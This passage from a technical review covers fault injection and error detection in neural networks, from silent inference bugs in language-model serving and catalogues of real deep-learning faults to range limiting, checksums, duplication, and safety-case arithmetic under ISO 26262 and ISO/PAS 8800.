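Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and releases them to a small group first. It said these checks missed the faults because the evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the evaluations didn't show the problems users were reporting. It also cited symptoms that differed between platforms and privacy rules that limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

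Noise can easily hide such a fault, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a bug affects 0.8% of requests and spoils half of those answers, lowering benchmark accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. If a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, random variation in the choice of questions has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Two independent samples would need about 77,000 questions each for a difference of 0.4 points to exceed the usual 95% margin. Using the same questions before and after a change would reduce the noise, but this would help only if the test requests passed through the faulty part of the service.

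Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software and planning to run evaluations continuously on the live service. It also added a test for unexpected characters and switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens. Fault injection could help check such evaluations. If an evaluation doesn't detect when a tester deliberately drops the top token in 1% of requests, it probably won't detect a bug that does the same.

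### Catalogues of real bugs

To choose realistic software faults, testers need to know which bugs occur in practice. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) identifies 92 types of fault in five categories: the model's structure, the shape and format of data, training, the use of GPUs, and calls to the framework. It draws on 1,059 discussions, bug reports and code changes, and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. In a survey of another 21 developers, 13 of the 15 groups of fault they were asked about had each been encountered by at least half of them.

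Training faults were the largest category, and included wrong labels, too little data, unsuitable learning rates and missing data preparation steps. They came up about four times as often in interviews as in the written sources, probably because developers can't easily resolve them by posting a question online. A collection of public bug reports will therefore contain too few of them.

One interviewee described loading data with its channels in the wrong position, and the program ran without any warning. A fault like this can move the input's values to the wrong places without changing any of them. Their minimum, maximum and average stay the same, so a range check would find nothing unusual. A tester could easily reproduce this fault by reordering an array, but not by flipping bits.

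The catalogue doesn't directly test TensorFI's assumption, because it leaves out the bugs that TensorFI is meant to represent. Humbatova and colleagues excluded bugs in the frameworks themselves and studied mistakes in the programs that use them. Chen and colleagues did roughly the opposite, so most of the faults in the catalogue fall outside TensorFI's fault model.

Recent studies of the software that runs language models are more relevant. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examines five such programs and reports that over 35% of bugs had symptoms other than a crash. Most of the others presumably did crash the program, and an injector that only changes values can't imitate a crash. *Ekka* (2026) analyses 70 reports of silent errors in two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was text that looked valid but scored worse on benchmarks.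 Others included gibberish, different answers to the same input, and broken tool calls.

Bugs in kernels, the specialised routines that run operators on a chip, caused 24.5% of the silent errors in *Ekka*. These bugs fit TensorFI's assumption best. The other causes were mistakes in the surrounding framework, mistakes in model-specific code, and numerical precision problems. Some of these would also corrupt an operator's output, but often on many inputs and in many operators at once.

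### How well seeded bugs match real ones

Mutation testing is another way to imitate bugs. Each altered version of a program is called a mutant, and a test "kills" a mutant if its result differs from the result on the original program. The share of mutants killed measures the quality of the tests. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) point out in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* that fault injection is instead meant to examine how a system detects and contains an error. A mutant that is useful for judging tests may not resemble a bug that remains in deployed software.

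*DeepMutation* (2018) brought the method to neural networks by altering training data, training programs and trained models. It left open how closely the results resemble human mistakes. Its successor, DeepMutation++, alters networks after training by adding noise to weights, shuffling them, setting neurons to zero, or removing and duplicating layers. Several of these changes are also ordinary fault injections. DeepCrime instead changes the data or the program before training, using 24 operations based on studies of real bugs. For example, it can mislabel some training data, remove an activation function or lower the learning rate. According to *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026), DeepMetis uses the share of killed mutants to guide the creation of new test inputs.

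Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ with 86 real bugs. They trained each original, faulty and mutated network five times, because training involves chance. For each test input t, they calculated the share of the five runs in which the original network was right and the altered one wrong. Call this share M(t) for a mutant and B(t) for the real bug. They then computed two scores:

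coupling = sum of min(M(t), B(t)) / sum of M(t)

overlap = sum of min(M(t), B(t)) / sum of max(M(t), B(t))

Coupling measures how often inputs that expose the mutant also expose the bug. Overlap also accounts for inputs that expose only the bug. The table gives a made-up example.

| Test image | M(t) | B(t) | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
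| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Coupling is 0.8/1.0 = 0.8, but overlap is only 0.8/2.6, or about 0.31, because the bug makes the network misclassify images that the mutant classifies correctly. A mutant can therefore have high coupling without resembling the bug. For example, if a bug made the network fail on every image, any mutant would have a coupling of 1.

Most of DeepCrime's operations had a median coupling of 0.5 to 0.6, but their overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. DeepMutation++ generally did worse. Setting neurons to zero gave its highest coupling, about 0.5, and none of its operations had an overlap above 0.2. Removing, adding or duplicating layers gave the least realistic results. DeepCrime had the higher median coupling for 56 of the 86 bugs and the higher overlap for 64. Ahmed and colleagues counted ties as wins for DeepCrime, but statistical tests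 that didn't depend on this rule also clearly favoured it.

Changing a trained network is thus a poor substitute for many bugs in training code or data, and even DeepCrime's mutants match them only loosely. Each DeepCrime mutant contains one mistake, but real bugs often combine several. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) assigns several fault types to a single fix if, for example, the fix changes both an activation function and the loss function. All 86 bugs in the comparison affected training programs or data, so it provides little evidence about bugs in operators or compilers. Changes to a trained network might imitate operator and compiler bugs better.

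Making mutants realistic also takes more time, because every DeepCrime mutant needs a new training run. Ahmed and colleagues needed days of computation for some individual systems, and they cite an estimate that mutating a trained network is about 150 times faster. Testers can't easily use real bugs instead, because many are hard to reproduce. Ahmed and colleagues cite one study that could reproduce only about 3% of reported deep-learning faults, and another that could reproduce only 52% of faults in curated collections.

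The way a tester seeds bugs can change the result. De Rosa and colleagues planted bugs in OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, using a rule-based tool and two language models trained on 5,007 real Python bugs. In 20 functions that all three altered, the rule-based bugs caused one service crash and seven silent failures, while the models' bugs caused five or six crashes and two or four silent failures, depending on the model. These are small numbers from software that isn't a neural network, and the study doesn't establish which mix of failures is closer to what real bugs cause. A tester should try more than one way of seeding bugs before relying on the proportion that fail silently.

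### Matching the fault model to the cause

The table matches common causes with suitable injections.

| Cause | What to inject | When the error should occur |
|---|---|---|
| Particle strike in a processor | Error patterns measured on that type of chip | Once, on one device |
| Bit flip in unprotected memory | Flipped bits in weights or the key-value cache | Until the program reloads or discards the value |
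| Defective processor | Measured patterns linked to one hardware unit | Repeatedly or in bursts, on one device |
| Bug in an operator or compiler | Offsets, zeros, or missing or misplaced elements, often across much of the output | Whenever the triggering condition holds, on every device with the same software |
| Precision bug | The affected operation, recomputed at the wrong precision | On every run that uses the faulty code |
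| Bug in token selection | Removed tokens, or unsuitable tokens with raised scores | Whenever the triggering condition holds |
| Wrong data format | Reordered or wrongly scaled inputs | On every input that passes through the faulty code |
| Bug in training | Changed training code or data, followed by retraining | From training onwards, in every copy of the model |
| Routing or configuration error | Misdirected requests or wrong settings in a test copy of the service | On the affected requests, until engineers correct the setting |
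| Crash or hang | A missing or late output | Once for a transient fault, or on every triggering input for a bug |

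## Protecting the model and using the results in a safety case

When fault injection shows that a network is vulnerable, engineers can add a protection and repeat the injections to measure how much it helps. The results can support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The table lists the main protections and their usual gaps.

| Protection | How it works | What it tends to miss |
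|---|---|---|
| Range limits | Force activations back into the range seen in fault-free runs | Wrong values inside that range |
| Checksums | Compare sums that two different calculations should make equal | Errors smaller than the rounding tolerance, and errors outside matrix multiplications |
| Selective duplication | Compute the most vulnerable parts twice and compare the results | Errors in the other parts, and bugs that affect both copies |
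| Online detectors | Monitor the network in service and sometimes run test inputs | Faults that spoil only a few inputs |

### Limiting activations

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* introduces a range limiter called Ranger. Before deployment, engineers run the fault-free network on about a fifth of its training data and record the largest and smallest output of each activation function. Ranger then replaces any value outside those limits with the nearest limit.

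Limiting only the activation functions would let large errors through from the steps between them. Suppose one ReLU never exceeds 10 in normal use and the next never exceeds 1,000. If a fault in the pooling step between them turns a 2 into 1,026, the second ReLU's limit only reduces it to 1,000. Pooling cannot produce a value larger than its largest input, so Ranger applies the limit of 10 to the pooling step too.

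In tests with single-bit flips in 32-bit fixed-point numbers, Ranger cut the average silent corruption rate of six image classifiers from 14.92% to 0.44%. It added about 0.5% to the arithmetic and did not reduce accuracy. The tests excluded faults in the last layer, where range limits help little because the values directly determine the output. That layer is usually small, so engineers can duplicate it with little overhead.

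Ranger helped the steering model Dave much less, reducing its corruption rate only from 20.42% to 7.35%. Retraining Dave to output degrees instead of radians helped, as did a tighter limit that covered 99.9% of the recorded values instead of all of them. With both changes, Ranger reduced the rate from 22.54% to 2.9%. The paper calls the resulting loss of accuracy marginal. The average steering error in fault-free driving rose only from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, but the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, rose from 6.1 to 8.6 degrees. The loss of accuracy would affect every journey, whereas faults are rare.

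The small braking network shows why it is hard to choose a limit. For the input (1, 2), h1 is 1.0, h2 should be 0.5, and the car should brake. The table shows what happens after a flip in bit 30 makes h2 enormous.

| Treatment of h2 | New h2 | Brake score | Continue score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 8.5 × 10³⁷ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | Continue |
| Cap at 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Continue |
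| Cap at 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.4 | Brake |
| Reset to zero | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Brake |

The cap at 2.0 removes almost all of the error, but the car still continues because h2 remains larger than h1. A value of 2.0 can also occur on healthy hardware, where the input (0, 4) gives h1 = 1.0 and h2 = 2.0 and the network normally answers "continue". No check that uses only these two activations can distinguish the healthy run from the capped faulty one. The cap at 0.9 corrects the faulty run, but it would also change the answer for (0, 4) to "brake".

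Resetting h2 to zero works here, but resetting h1 to zero does not. If a fault makes h1 enormous and the protection resets it to zero, the scores are 0.25 for "brake" and 0.5 for "continue", so the car continues. Capping h1 at 2.0 instead would give scores of 2.25 for "brake" and 1.5 for "continue", so the car would brake.

### Retesting with different faults

In larger networks, how well a protection works also depends on the type of fault. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* compares Ranger with Clipper, which resets out-of-range values to zero. Both worked well against single bit flips in activations in most of the networks tested. Against flips in weights, Clipper reduced silent corruption more than fiftyfold, to about 1% or less, but Ranger was much less effective, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. One corrupted weight can push many activations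 out of range together, and Ranger sets them all to the same maximum, which probably passes a large false pattern to the next layer.

Ranger's developers assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so they tested only errors in computation. Their results were sound for those faults but unreliable for weight faults. Esposito and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of protections could change with the level of injection.

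The Ranger paper rejects resetting out-of-range activations to zero because this spoiled the results for three of five VGG-16 images. Those five are probably the only images, out of 50,000, whose activations exceeded the limits without a fault. If so, resetting would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.006 percentage points, which is a weak reason to reject it.

Engineers should therefore keep some types of fault out of tuning and use them only for the final test. These could include faults in other layers, lasting faults, error patterns measured on the actual chip, and the small offsets that software bugs often cause. For example, a bug that adds 0.6 to h2 in the braking network raises it to 1.1. A cap of 2.0 has no effect because the value is still below it, and the car continues.

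### Checksums on matrix multiplication

A checksum test adds up each row of a matrix product in two ways. Take Y = AW with

A = [1 2; 3 4], W = [2 1; 0 3], Y = [2 7; 6 15]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The rows of Y add up to 9 and 21. Adding up the rows of W first gives 3 and 3, and multiplying A by this column also gives 9 and 21. If a fault changes the 7 in Y to 11, the first row adds up to 13 and no longer matches.

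*V-ABFT* (2026) describes how to locate the error with a second sum, which multiplies each value by its column number. The first row should give 2 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 16 but now gives 2 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 24. Dividing this difference of 8 by the difference of 4 in the plain sum gives 2, the column of the error, and subtracting 4 there restores the 7. This correction assumes at most one error per row, but a defective GPU can corrupt thousands of values together.

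Detection adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic for two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns. The total overhead is higher because the chip has to read the values from memory again, and Huang and colleagues point out that memory access already limits the speed of language models. Checksums can also miss a corrupted weight. If the hardware calculates the row sums of W after the corruption, both sides of the check use the wrong weight and produce matching results.

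Integer sums match exactly on healthy hardware, but floating-point sums differ slightly because of rounding, so the test needs a tolerance. The standard formula for this tolerance fails for large matrices in bfloat16. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) instead measured about 80 million row differences on fault-free hardware and set the tolerance to allow one false alarm per million multiplications. A model that performs 200 multiplications of this size to read a long prompt would raise a false alarm about once in 5,000 prompts.

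| Single bit flipped in a bfloat16 result | Detected |
|---|---|
| Exponent | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Sign | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| Upper four fraction bits | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Lower three fraction bits | 0 of 200 |

Khosla set a pass mark of 90% for exponent flips before collecting any data, and the detector fell short of it. The detector missed flips because its tolerance allows a single value to be wrong by about 13, while the values in these matrices have a typical size of about 21. An exponent flip that shrinks a 10 to almost zero therefore goes undetected. The detector also caught no errors in 600 trials that flipped up to four low fraction bits.

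An error in the analysis code initially hid some successful detections. A comparison such as "greater than the tolerance" is false when the result is "not a number", so a program can classify the clearest sign of a fault as normal. Correcting how the code handled infinite and undefined values raised the detection rate by up to 14 percentage points in some tests.

Evidence from defective hardware is less encouraging. Ma and colleagues also tried checksums on their 15 faulty servers, using 32-bit numbers, and according to Khosla the checksums missed the corruption on 14. Three of the servers had produced no errors in the main comparison, so the checksums may have had nothing to detect on some of those. Ma and colleagues attribute the misses to errors too small to distinguish from rounding errors.

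Engineers can save time by checking only the layers where errors do the most harm. Huang and colleagues report that protecting the attention output and down-projection layers of three language models would prevent 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults while covering about 31% of the matrix arithmetic. They estimated the overhead from the amount of arithmetic rather than from measured running time.

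### Selective duplication

*HarDNN* (2020) ranks a network's feature maps, the grids of activations that its convolution filters produce, by vulnerability. It then duplicates the filters that produce the most vulnerable maps. A mismatch between the original and duplicate maps signals an error, and the network discards the duplicates before the next layer. The comparison can run in the background while later layers continue. This saves time, but the system may detect an error only after those layers have used the faulty values.

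The Ranger paper reports that selective duplication gives about 60% coverage for 30% extra computation, while running three copies and taking a vote gives 100% coverage for 200% extra. These figures apply to transient hardware faults, not software bugs.

Language models can be protected with less overhead by checking only the first token of an answer, which is especially vulnerable to faults. Huang and colleagues generate this token twice, reusing the stored prompt context for the second attempt, and start again if the two tokens differ. This detected 82.20% of the harmful computation faults and delayed the first token by only 3.37%. Most of the missed faults had already damaged the stored context, so both attempts gave the same wrong token. The method works only with greedy decoding.

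Another of their proposals uses 8-bit integers in the down-projection layers. On a science quiz, this raised the accuracy of runs with a fault from 81.76% to 83.01% but lowered fault-free accuracy from 85.20% to 84.39%. If p is the share of answers affected by a fault, the change is worthwhile only when

1.25p > 0.81(1 − p)

which requires p to be above about 39%. Faults are vastly rarer than that, so the protection would make the average answer worse. It could still make sense if faults caused much more serious mistakes than the format does.

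### Detecting faults in service

Other detectors monitor the network while it runs. Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, developed a two-stage detector and tested it on 4,160 stuck bits in the weights of ResNet-20, a small image classifier.

The detector adds up the outputs of each convolutional layer and stops the run if a sum is more than six standard deviations above the fault-free average of a reference layer. This catches most faults in the top exponent bit, which make activations enormous.

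If the run finishes, the detector compares the two highest category scores. If the scores are close, a minor error could have changed the answer, so the detector runs test images with known results. Any unexpected result reveals a fault. The table shows how coverage depends on the number of test images.

| Test images | Wrong answers detected | Dangerous faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| None (layer sums only) | 98.53% | 17.22% |
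| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% |

The 99.67% coverage is a share of wrong answers, not of separate faults. Turco and colleagues describe the errors that leave no visible trace in the layer sums as 1.4% of all critical faults, but this figure is also a share of wrong answers. Checking the layer sums caught only about 111 of the 645 faults that caused at least one wrong answer. Those 111 caused most of the wrong answers, while the other 534 or so each affected only a few images.

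Such faults can still matter. If a permanent fault makes a network misread one image in 10,000, the error would occur about every five and a half minutes in a car that processes 30 images a second. Even with 21 test images, the detector missed about 48 of the dangerous faults.

Turco and colleagues tuned the detector on 8,000 images and tested it on another 2,000, repeating this with ten random splits. They don't describe splitting the faults in a similar way, so the test measures how well the detector handles new images but not new faults. The set of 21 test images also more than doubles the computation, because about 5.5% of healthy inputs trigger it, adding an average of 1.16 runs per input. A set of five would add about 28%. Because the faults are permanent, a car could instead run the test images at fixed intervals, though a fault might then go unnoticed for longer.

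Comparing a checksum of all the stored weights with its original value would reveal every single-bit change in them and would be simpler than using test images. It would not detect a defective arithmetic unit, but test images might.

Training needs different detectors because an error can alter the model permanently. *TrainSDC* (2026) repeats certain attention calculations, monitors the growth of activations, and triggers a replay of a suspicious step before the model's weights are updated. It detected 71% of the errors injected into a Llama model and 63% of those in a smaller Qwen model, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. When the number of corrupted values increased from 10 to 100,000, the detection rate rose from 43% to 86% for Llama and from 41% to 78% for Qwen.

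### From test results to a failure rate

A safety case for a car needs to show how often faults lead to hazards, not just how often they change a network's output. For random hardware faults,

hazard rate = fault rate × share of faults that corrupt the output × share of corruptions that cause a hazard

The figures in the following table are invented. The limit is the automotive one of 10 per billion hours.

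| Case | Faults per billion hours | Faults that corrupt the output | Corruptions that cause a hazard | Hazards per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 2,000 | 5% | 2% | 2 |
| Less favourable shares | 2,000 | 15% | 10% | 30 |

The original claim meets the limit comfortably, while the other case exceeds it threefold. Both changes are plausible. When Esposito and colleagues replaced flipped weights with faults in GPU instructions, critical corruption rose as much as threefold in one network. If the 2% came from one hazard in 50 simulated drives, its 95% confidence interval would reach almost 11%, which alone would push the original claim just above the limit.

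The formula also leaves out crashes. If 10% of the 2,000 faults stop the program and 5% of those stops cause a hazard, crashes alone add 10 hazards per billion hours, which is the whole limit.

A protection reduces the hazard rate only to the extent that it catches dangerous errors. If a detector catches 90% of all corruptions but only half of those that would lead to a hazard, the rate in the less favourable case falls from 30 to 15, not to 3. The car also needs a safe response to every alarm, such as switching to a backup system or, if there is enough time, repeating the calculation.

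*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* adds the severity of each outcome. For each type of fault i, it calculates

loss(i) = P_failure(i) × [(1 − P_detection(i)) + (1 − P_mitigation(i))]

and then adds up loss(i) × severity(i) over all the types. With 99% detection and 98% mitigation, the bracket is 0.03. With no protection at all it would be 2, so the loss would be twice the probability of the fault itself. The formula is therefore a reasonable approximation only when detection and mitigation are both close to perfect.

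For images from traffic cameras, the paper gives an error a severity of 1 if the network mistakes a road user for something less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian for a car or for empty background, and 0 otherwise. Weight faults most often made the network classify other objects as cars, which was usually harmless by this rule. Activation faults most often made it classify objects as background, which always counted as critical. A single corruption rate would not show this difference in severity.

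These calculations do not cover software bugs. Engineers need separate evidence about how often the conditions that trigger a bug arise and how well their development process prevents or finds bugs.

### What the standards ask for

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) includes an assessment based on ISO 26262 that lists fault injection as a way to test safety mechanisms, such as comparisons between redundant inputs or between related sensors. These tests provide evidence that a safety mechanism responds to the failures it is meant to handle.

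ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts existing standards to AI. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and builds on ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when an AI system performs inadequately without malfunctioning. It includes a section on fault models and an annex on gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. Its scope statement also covers architectural measures to control failures and the evidence needed to support a safety argument.

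ISO/PAS 8800 sets out principles for building a safety argument for each project. Its introduction explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers therefore have to justify their own choice of faults, injection sites and pass criteria.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates the requirements and applies some of them to a traffic-sign detector. Developers have to meet ISO 26262 to argue that random hardware faults and conventional design faults pose no unreasonable risk, so evidence from bit flips belongs mainly in that part of the argument. In the example, Hawkins assumes that both kinds of fault have been dealt with elsewhere. This division of work is reasonable, but the hardware and AI teams need to share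 their results because the network determines which hardware errors become dangerous.

The same document restates some requirements that would improve any injection campaign. Every test of an AI component needs pass and fail criteria, and developers must assess how differences between the development computer and the target system could affect safety. Results from flipping bits in 32-bit numbers on a workstation may have little relevance to a car that runs the network in 8-bit integers.

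A pass mark can come from a requirement like the one in the traffic-sign example, where the network must detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. At 50 kilometres per hour and 30 frames per second, a car covers that distance in about 170 frames, so the network could miss the sign in eight of them and still pass. It would pass with a transient fault that spoils one frame, but not with a corrupted weight that hides the sign in every frame.

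ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving, was still in preparation when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. Outside the road sector, ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives general guidance on using AI in safety functions. In aviation, DO-178C was the main document for certifying airborne software in 2021, and the European regulator EASA had begun to issue guidance on machine learning. Tambon and colleagues, who reviewed the field that year, found no released standard specifically for certifying machine learning, but their review excluded hardware faults.

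### What a battery assessment left untested

Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. An estimate that is too low could lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, to thermal runaway, in which the battery heats itself uncontrollably. Their design therefore adds a simple non-AI monitor that reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block an unsafe estimate.

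They held single bits at 0 or 1 in the recorded voltage, current and temperature values before the network received them. Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimate and temperature faults the smallest. Bits stuck at 0 changed the temperature data more than they changed the other inputs, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain this order. The effect also depended on the battery's state. One stuck bit in the voltage mattered only below about 44% charge, because above that the bit already had the stuck value.

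These tests are useful for studying sensor faults, but they leave several questions open. Skoglund and colleagues excluded the sign bit and the top exponent bit because the resulting values could crash the program. They reported the size of the errors but not their direction, although underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. Their data covered only discharging, and they left testing the monitor for future work.

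Injecting faults inside the network would test a different part of the safety argument. A wrong voltage reading may reach both the network and the monitor, so one fault can cause errors in both. If a weight is wrong instead, the sensor readings are still consistent and pass every input check, so only the monitor can stop the bad estimate. For example, a tester could corrupt a weight so that the network reports 60% when the battery is 95% full, then check whether the monitor stops the charging in time.

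Internal injection would also distinguish brief errors from lasting ones. For each estimate, the network processes 300 time steps and carries information between them in an internal memory, which it clears before the next estimate. A transient error in that memory can therefore spoil only one estimate, while a corrupted weight can distort every estimate until the system reloads the network.

### Questions for an assessor

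An assessor who receives a report on a fault-injection campaign can use the following questions to judge how far it supports a safety claim.

1. Which real faults do the injected errors represent, and what measurements support the match? The answer should name the chip, the number format and any memory protection.

2. Did the developers fix the pass mark before they saw the results? Khosla could not quietly turn a 76% detection rate into a success because the 90% target was already on record.

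3. What counted as a failure (a changed label, a large steering error or a hazard on the road), and does the report give the direction of errors as well as their size?

4. How many independent faults did the campaign include, as opposed to the total number of runs?

5. Did the testers choose the faults at random or search for harmful ones, and does the failure-rate calculation allow for that choice?

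6. Does the coverage figure count wrong answers or distinct faults? For the Turin detector's first stage, the difference was 98.53% against 17.22%.

7. Which faults did the developers keep out of the tuning process, and how did the protection perform on them?

8. How often does the protection raise a false alarm or change a correct answer on healthy hardware?

9. What does the vehicle do after an alarm, crash or missing output, and did anyone test that response in a moving vehicle or a simulator?

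10. Where does the safety case deal with faults that the campaign left out, such as software bugs, training mistakes and failures of the protection itself?

11. Which changes to the network, compiler or chip would require a new campaign, and do the records allow someone else to repeat the old one?
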